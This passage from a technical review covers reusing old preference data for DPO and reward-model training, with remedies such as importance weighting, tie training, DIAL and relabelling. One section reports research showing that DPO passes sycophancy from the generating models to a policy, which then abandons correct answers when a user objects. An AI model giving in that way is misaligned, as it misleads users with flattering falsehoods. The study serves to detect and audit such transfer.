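In all these experiments, an existing reward or preference model labelled the policy's own responses. If that model has an outdated preference for hedging, it will mark the new policy's hedged answers as chosen, and DPO will train directly on them.

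### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They sorted responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five tiers using a reward model's scores, then trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on different combinations. When the rejected response always came from the worst tier, raising the chosen response from the low tier to the best tier increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response always came from the best tier, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5%, depending on the rejected response's tier.

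Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, are more hopeful about old data. They removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the remaining chosen responses came from weaker models than the ones they trained. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs, from the same starting point, raised it slightly to 64.5. Their explanation is that a pair shows a direction of improvement, which a strong model can follow beyond the quality of the better response.

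DPO can amplify a small difference between chosen and rejected responses far beyond what appears in the training pairs. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1. It wrote 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both responses had three headings. Similarly, old pairs that reflect an outdated preference for slightly more hedging could produce a policy that hedges far more than any response in the data.

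The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Even Pan and colleagues' low-tier chosen responses raised the win rate well above the untrained policy's 12.7%, so a difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses was enough for some improvement. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters too, since they must not be much worse than the policy's own. Above that minimum, Geng and colleagues found that the size of the difference mattered most, whereas Pan and colleagues gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points from widening it while keeping the chosen responses the same. The choice of benchmark may explain part of this disagreement. Geng and colleagues averaged over tests of knowledge, mathematics and other skills, while Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects in chat and gained only about one point on grade-school mathematics from raising the chosen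 tier from low to best.

### What pairs from a strong and a weak model encode

Geng and colleagues applied their idea by having a small model write every chosen response and an even smaller one write every rejected response, with no judge to check them. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters matched the results of the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as judge. The open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) was trained using the same method with a much wider gap in model size, pairing chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Its developers combined these pairs with others that a GPT model had judged. In chat data, they also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens, because the larger model writes longer responses.

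Length is only one such difference. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that if one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones, a rule that looks only at a feature $f$ matches the labels with accuracy

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|p_f(\text{chosen model}) - p_f(\text{rejected model})\big|$$

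where $p_f$ is how often each model's responses have the feature. In the list example, the accuracy would be 75%. More data from the same two models does not reduce it. Drawing from many models helps because the one that uses more lists is sometimes on the rejected side.

In their experiments, DPO on data from many models raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by an average of 0.14. Using more models without a judge recovered part of the loss for most policies. The single-pair result conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success with one pair. The experiments used different policies and different models to write the preference pairs, and neither paper shows which difference mattered.

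The same reasoning may explain a failure that Wang and colleagues report. They tried pairs in which Qwen wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one, and left out cases where the policy's response scored higher. This worked less well than using only the policy's own responses. They attribute this to noise in the preferences, but every chosen response also came from Qwen, so DPO could learn to imitate Qwen's style instead of its quality.

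Preference pairs can also pass on habits that aren't visible in the text. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions they could answer correctly, then had the user object. OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B.

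To test whether this difference was the cause, they trained 15 policies on the same prompts with different pairs of models. The log of the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the policies' rates. Training on the original Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping their labels lowered it to 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the chosen responses.

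Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Drawing responses from many models reduced the increase in sycophancy but did not eliminate it, probably because larger models tend to be both better and more sycophantic.

The labels were mostly right, since the 32B model writes better responses, but they also passed on one of its weaknesses. Auditors of such data should therefore test the two generating models directly, if they are still available, for sycophancy, refusals, hedging and other behaviors developers do not want to strengthen.

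### Preferences tied to exact wording

DPO also seems to learn preferences that generalize less well than those learned by a separate reward model. DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho(y)$, can be used to rank responses, as a separate (explicit) reward model can. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds on the same UltraFeedback pairs, starting from the same six language models. The table gives their average accuracy.

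| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, $h$. In a simplified analysis where these representations stay fixed, one training step changes the score of a new response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

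$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

A new response scores higher if its representation is closer to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the preference carries over to new wording. The implicit reward, by contrast, depends on the probabilities of individual tokens. Raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the two are alternatives at the same point in the response.

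In a small test, Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and implicit rewards to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both were perfectly accurate on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models stayed perfectly accurate, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

A new model phrases things differently from an old one, so the preferences in old pairs, both sound and outdated, may carry over less well through DPO than through an explicit reward model. For example, a learned reward for "I may be wrong" may not extend to "please check this date". Nobody has tested this with an old and a new generating model, and DPO's implicit reward does not always generalise worse, since it has done better on mathematics and code.

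### A starting point for each case

Comparing the policy's own responses with the available ones, as Sun and colleagues do, takes little compute and shows which row of the table below applies. The judge needs to be current, or the comparison will repeat the judge's old preferences. The suggestions combine results from different experiments, mostly on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, so developers should compare the leading options in a short training run.

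| Policy's stage of training | Type of task | Generating models compared with the policy | Pairs to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Most tasks | Clearly better | Responses from several other models for one round, then the policy's own |
| Already trained on preferences | Mathematics and code | Similar or better | Mostly the policy's own, with checked answers |
| Already trained on preferences | Creative writing and recommendations | Similar or better | About half the policy's own and half the best responses from other models |
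| Any | Factual questions | Much more knowledgeable | The policy's own, or stronger responses without claims the policy cannot recall |
| Any | Most tasks | Somewhat weaker | Old pairs whose preferences still hold, mixed with the policy's own |
| Any | Most tasks | Much weaker | The policy's own, with new labels |
| Any, with no judge available | Most tasks | One stronger and one weaker model | Several such pairs of models, after testing each model for unwanted habits |

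## Correcting old preference data without new human labels

When new labels cost too much, developers can try to correct the old comparisons. They can change how much each pair counts, add pairs of responses that are equal in quality, adapt the reward model to the new model's unlabelled responses, or change the labels or scores. In the hedging example, a reward model trained on the weak model's pairs scores confident answers 0.62 below hedged ones, but for the strong model it should score them 0.62 above.

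### Giving old pairs different weights

Importance weighting makes an old dataset resemble the one that the new model would have produced. A pair counts for more if the new model is more likely than the old one to write its two responses, and for less if it is less likely. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

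In the hedging example, hedged answers are correct 60% of the time for both models, so only the confident answer affects the weight. Confident answers are correct 90% of the time for the strong model and 30% of the time for the weak model. A pair with a correct confident answer therefore gets a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a pair with a wrong confident answer gets 0.1/0.7 = 0.14.

| Correct response | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share after weighting |
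|---|---|---|---|
| Only the confident one | 12% | 3 | 36% |
| Only the hedged one | 42% | 0.14 | 6% |
| Both | 18% | 3 | 54% |
| Neither | 28% | 0.14 | 4% |

The weighted shares match those in the strong model's own pairs, where labellers prefer the confident response 65% of the time. A reward model that detects only confidence would learn the right value, +0.62, from these weighted pairs.

After reweighting, a minority of the pairs supplies most of the evidence. This reduces the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, to 37% of the original, so the 10,000 old pairs carry about as much information as 3,700 unweighted ones. If the weak model's confident answers had been correct only 1% of the time, the weights would be 90 and 0.1, and the effective sample size would fall to about 120. If the model had never given a correct confident answer, no weighting could help, because confident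 answers would have lost or tied in every old pair.

To use these weights, developers have to know which confident answers are correct. With an answer key, they could check a few hundred of the strong model's answers and estimate the 90% figure from them. Without one, they would have to use the two models' probabilities for the full text, which depend on wording as well as correctness. If the new model gives each token of a 100-token response 1.1 times the probability that the old one did, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole response is about 14,000. A few pairs worded the way the new model writes could then outweigh the rest of the dataset.

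### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues apply importance weighting while a policy trains. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on labelled pairs from the starting policy.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Calculate how probable each old response is under the starting policy and under the current one.
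4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs, using weights from step 3.
5. Resume training the policy, measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, and repeat from step 3.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat instructions. A reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of people and judged the final policies. The table shows how often it preferred each policy's responses to the reference responses in the dataset. The corrected policies went through three stages of training.

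| Policy and task | Standard RLHF | DPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 43.7% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 64.8% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 70.3% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 67.6% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and the others come from one run each. The method also worked when a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, supplied the labels and judged the results (70.4%, compared with 57.0% for standard RLHF). The method took about 19% more computing time.

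The gains for summaries are large, but the weights may not have caused most of them. Raw weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, after an adjustment that caps them at 10. With these settings, no pair's weight can increase by more than 0.2%, and a pair that has become $e^{200}$ times less probable keeps 82% of its weight. In the hedging example, the same exponent would change the weights of 3 and 0.14 to 1.001 and 0.998, and the reward model would still prefer hedged answers.

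In a separate test using single runs with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the gain. Exponents of up to 0.03 gave similar results to 0.001, with no clear trend. The experiments support retraining in stages, but they don't test whether importance weighting can reverse an outdated preference in real text.

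The theory also gives a reason to keep the weights small. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. A maximum weight of 3 therefore requires nine times as many pairs as a maximum weight of 1 for the same guarantee. Flattening the weights reduces the number of pairs needed but brings back some of the old bias.

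The method needs the old model's probability for every response. Developers who have lost access to that model, or whose dataset mixes many sources, may not be able to calculate it. A variant of DPO called Weighted Preference Optimization avoids this problem because it multiplies the loss by only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is a proper correction only if the old model was equally likely to write every response. The variant beat ordinary DPO in three of their six settings.

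### Adding pairs of equal quality

Moya and colleagues propose tie training alongside their theorem on spurious weights. The method requires no knowledge of the old model. Developers collect pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in a spurious attribute, choose the "winner" of each pair by coin flip, and mix these ties with the ordinary pairs, keeping the same loss function.

Random labels have a useful effect because of the shape of that loss. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the average loss over the two possible labels is

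$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. A model that favours one response loses more when the coin goes against it than it gains when the coin agrees. The cheapest way to reduce the loss is to stop scoring the attribute. The causal features are the same on both sides of the tie, so their weights get no push in either direction.

The table shows the results of adding ties to the weak model's pairs in the hedging example and then training the strong model with β = 0.5. Each tie has one confident and one hedged response.

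| Ties added per old mixed pair | Confident response preferred | Score for confidence | Strong model's acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | −0.62 | 67% |
| 1 | 42.5% | −0.30 | 71% |
| 3 | 46% | −0.15 | 73% |
| 9 | 48.5% | −0.06 | 74% |

The strong model starts with 75% acceptable answers, so ties can undo nearly all the harm. They cannot raise that share to the 83% that its own labelled pairs would give, because coin flips can pull the preference towards 50% but not past it.

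In the straight-line approximation that Moya and colleagues use, the spurious weight shrinks at least to the fraction

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

of its former size. Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, and $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$ are the average squared differences in the attribute in ordinary pairs and in ties. The formula assumes that these differences are equally large in all spurious directions. With equal numbers and equal differences, the weight halves, as it roughly does in the example. If the squared differences in the ties are five times as large, the weight drops to a sixth.

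Ties also help the reward model that can partly judge correctness, using an estimate that is 80% accurate. Adding one tie per old pair, with the same estimated correctness on both sides, changes the model's weight on confidence from −0.40 to −0.19 and raises its weight on correctness from 1.12 to 1.19.

Ties also helped in the experiments with neural networks. When spurious correlations were reversed, making ties a quarter of the training data raised the small network's rate of picking the better item from about 25% to about 70%. In the hotel task, near-ties raised Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy from 74% to 83% when the irrelevant attributes had no relation to quality, and from 64% to 87% when the relation was reversed. Accuracy on pairs like the original training data stayed at 92%.

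### Finding ties and choosing among them

The old data already contains some ties. In 46% of the weak model's mixed pairs, both answers are correct or both are wrong, and a coin flip decided the label. Counting each of those pairs twice would move the score for confidence from −0.62 to −0.42. Developers who discard comparisons that annotators found too close to call, as Llama 3's did, lose possible ties. They could instead keep these pairs and replace the labels with coin flips, since a hesitant annotator may have relied on a surface feature.

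Editing responses gives more control. Someone who suspects a bias towards emojis can remove the emojis from a response and pair the result with the original as a tie. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) did this and asked which ties were worth training on. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both versions the same score, so they trained a model on the ordinary pairs, measured the gap between its scores for the two versions in each tie, and kept the ties with the largest gaps. Then they retrained from scratch on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

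Under some simplifying assumptions, including a bell-shaped distribution of attribute differences, a tie with gap $m$ is expected to reduce spurious reliance in proportion to $m \tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a gap of 2 would therefore reduce it about 3.3 times as much as a tie with a gap of 1.

The experiments again used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 5,000 ordinary pairs for each task. One task was a new version of the hotel comparison. In the other, the safe response was always preferred, and the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis so that safe responses usually had more of them. The table gives the model's accuracy on new pairs.

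| Test pairs | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, irrelevant details unrelated to quality | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels, relation reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis unrelated to safety | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Accuracy also improved in the rows with unrelated attributes, which suggests that the model didn't just learn the opposite shortcut. That shortcut could have raised accuracy on reversed pairs, but would have lowered it where the attribute carried no information. With emojis, training on all the ties reduced accuracy on pairs like the training data from 96.1% to 92.6%. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, showed the same advantage for selected ties. Its accuracy on reversed hotel pairs rose from 12.7% without ties to 62.6% with 500 selected ties, but only to 27.2%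 with 500 random ones.

The ties helped less when the researchers started from the model already trained on the ordinary pairs instead of retraining from the beginning. All 2,000 ties raised that model's accuracy on reversed hotel pairs to only 80.2%, and its scores remained about as sensitive to irrelevant details as before.

The researchers knew the spurious attribute in these tasks and could change it without affecting quality. This is harder with hedging, because a warning improves a wrong answer and makes a correct one slightly worse. A response with a hedge and the same response without one are therefore rarely tied in quality. If developers treat them as ties anyway, the model may stop hedging even where it should. Pairs judged equal overall, by people or against an answer key, would make safer ties.

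When nobody knows which attribute is at fault, an earlier method called RRM offers another source of tied pairs. It takes two responses to other prompts and labels them a tie for the current prompt, since neither answers it. Moya and colleagues point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that such responses usually differ in substance as well as style, so the theory of tie training doesn't cover them.

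### Adapting to the new model's unlabelled responses

Responses from a new model are cheap to generate, but labelling them is expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) proposed two ways to use the unlabelled responses to keep a reward model up to date. The first trains the reward model to form more robust internal representations of the policy's responses while it continues to learn from the old human labels. The second creates artificial preference pairs and adds them to the old data.

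To create those pairs, the method samples several responses to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. If one group is large enough, a response from it becomes the chosen response, and one from another group becomes the rejected response. This treats the policy's most common answer as its best. For the strong model in the hedging example, that is often a good guess on factual questions, because its confident answers are usually right. But if the developers have already trained it against the old reward model, 78% of its answers are hedged. The largest group may then be hedged, and the new pairs would reinforce the old preference.

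Lang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks. When Ackermann and colleagues wrote their own version of the artificial-pair method, it did worse than standard RLHF in three of four settings. Implementation details could explain some of the difference, and the results for Pythia 1B varied widely between runs.

DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, introduce, creates no new labels. It trains a reward model to represent old and new responses in the same way, in the hope that preferences learned from the old ones will carry over. The model has two outputs, a reward and a "critic" score. Each training step has three parts:

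1. The critic learns to give old responses higher scores than new ones. The gap estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other.
2. The language model underneath changes its internal representations to shrink that gap.
3. The reward output learns from the labelled old pairs as usual.

The theoretical argument for this is a bound on the error on new responses:

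$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \;\leq\; \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

where $W_1$ is the distance between the old and new responses and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change from one response to a similar one.

In tests with Gemma-2b, a small Google model, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when the labelled pairs were in English and the test pairs were in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% when the labelled text was formal and the test text was ordinary Reddit writing. DIAL suits these cases because the content stays much the same while the language or style changes.

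Wu and Choudhury also ran an experiment closer to the problem of a changing policy. They used 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, they sampled one response per prompt and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to those responses. Over three runs, the policy learned to make the right choice faster than one trained against a fixed reward model, and it did better on held-out prompts. They did not compare DIAL with a reward model trained on fresh labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the possible improvement DIAL achieved.

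DIAL is most likely to fail when a preference is reversed. Suppose its internal representation records only whether an answer is confident. Each old pair and each new pair has one confident and one hedged response, so the critic cannot distinguish old responses from new ones and provides no correction. The reward model still matches only 35% of the labels on the new pairs. The bound does not rule out this failure because it uses the distance between the responses themselves, while DIAL reduces the distance between their representations.

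Making the two sets of responses look alike also conflicts with representing correctness accurately. In the example, 45% of the weak model's responses are correct, compared with 75% of the strong model's, so matching the sets would place some of the strong model's correct answers among the weak model's wrong ones. The better the new model is, the stronger this effect becomes.

Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in an odd-one-out task. If the labelled examples ask for the vegetable among fruits and the new ones ask for the fruit among vegetables, the model can match the two sets and still learn to reward "not fruit". They suggest using more varied new examples. With varied categories of food, DIAL reduced such shortcuts, raising average accuracy from 32% to 56% (guessing would give 20%).

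### Relabelling with a newer judge

Relabelling the old pairs with a newer language model can help when the old labels were wrong, but not when they were already correct. A perfect judge would prefer the confident response in 35% of the weak model's pairs, as the original labellers did.

An imperfect judge can give a false impression of progress. Suppose it assesses each answer's correctness with 80% accuracy and picks at random when it rates both answers the same. On the weak model's pairs, it would choose the confident response 41% of the time, and the penalty on confidence would shrink from −0.62 to −0.36, but only because the judge's errors add noise to the labels.

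The same judge is much more useful on the strong model's pairs. It would prefer the confident response in 59% of them, and training against a reward model fitted to those labels would raise the strong model's acceptable answers from 75% to 80%. Developers with a reasonable judge should therefore use it on new responses before old ones.

New responses also matter because a judge can only choose between the two responses in a pair. In 28% of the weak model's mixed pairs, both answers are wrong, and relabelling cannot produce a correct one. This limits DPO in particular, since it trains directly on the chosen responses. For the same reason, relabelling could not have fixed Amazon's outdated translation pairs.

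The judge may also be biased. In the study of image questions, for example, AI judges preferred padded and hedged answers. Developers should test the judge with edited responses before using it on a whole dataset, and show it each pair in both orders. Ackermann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever summary came first, so in their evaluation they counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Such pairs could also be used for tie training, once someone has checked that the responses are about equally good.

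### Correcting the score for a known attribute

If an audit has identified the attribute at fault, developers can adjust for it directly. *Selective Tie Learning* lists methods that penalise length in the DPO objective and others that separate length from quality inside a reward model. For hedging, developers could add a fixed bonus for confidence to the old reward model's score. With a bonus of 0.62, which cancels the outdated penalty, 75% of the strong model's answers are acceptable. With a bonus of 1.24, which gives confidence its correct value, 83% are.

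Nothing in the old data indicates which bonus is right. A fixed bonus also applies to every question, including those the strong model still gets wrong. On a difficult topic where its confident answers are correct 40% of the time and its hedged ones 60%, the bonus of 1.24 would lower the share of acceptable answers from 50% to 44%.

Balancing the old pairs so that the attribute no longer predicts the label removes the need to choose a bonus, but the correction may not carry over to a new model. After Kutalev and Markoff balanced their pairs for length, their reward model still often gave lower scores to the target model's shorter responses when they were better. Hiding the attribute from the reward model may not be enough either, as the spread of emojis in Meta's chat model showed.

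### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ most in the information they need and in whether they can turn an outdated preference around or only weaken it.

| Remedy | What developers need | Can it reverse an outdated preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Both models' probabilities for the old responses, or checked answers, plus old examples of what the new model does well | Yes, but heavily flattened weights may not |
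| Tie training | Pairs of equal quality that differ in the attribute | No, it only weakens the preference |
| Selective tie learning | A pool of ties, usually made by editing a known attribute, and a model trained on the old pairs | No, but it needs fewer ties |
| Reward learning on policy | Unlabelled new responses whose most common answer is usually the best | Only if that answer does not share the old bias |
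| DIAL | Unlabelled new responses | Not reliably |
| Relabelling old pairs | A more accurate judge | No, if the old labels were correct |
| Labelling new pairs with a model | New responses and a judge without the old bias | Yes |
| Adjusting the score | The attribute and its correct value for the new model | Yes |

A small number of human labels makes several of these remedies safer. In the hedging example, 500 labelled mixed pairs from the strong model would let developers estimate the correct value of confidence as 0.62, give or take 0.18, and set the bonus from that. Ties are a better choice when developers suspect a bias but can't collect that many labels. Too many ties leave the model neutral on the attribute, whereas too large a bonus creates a bias in the opposite direction.
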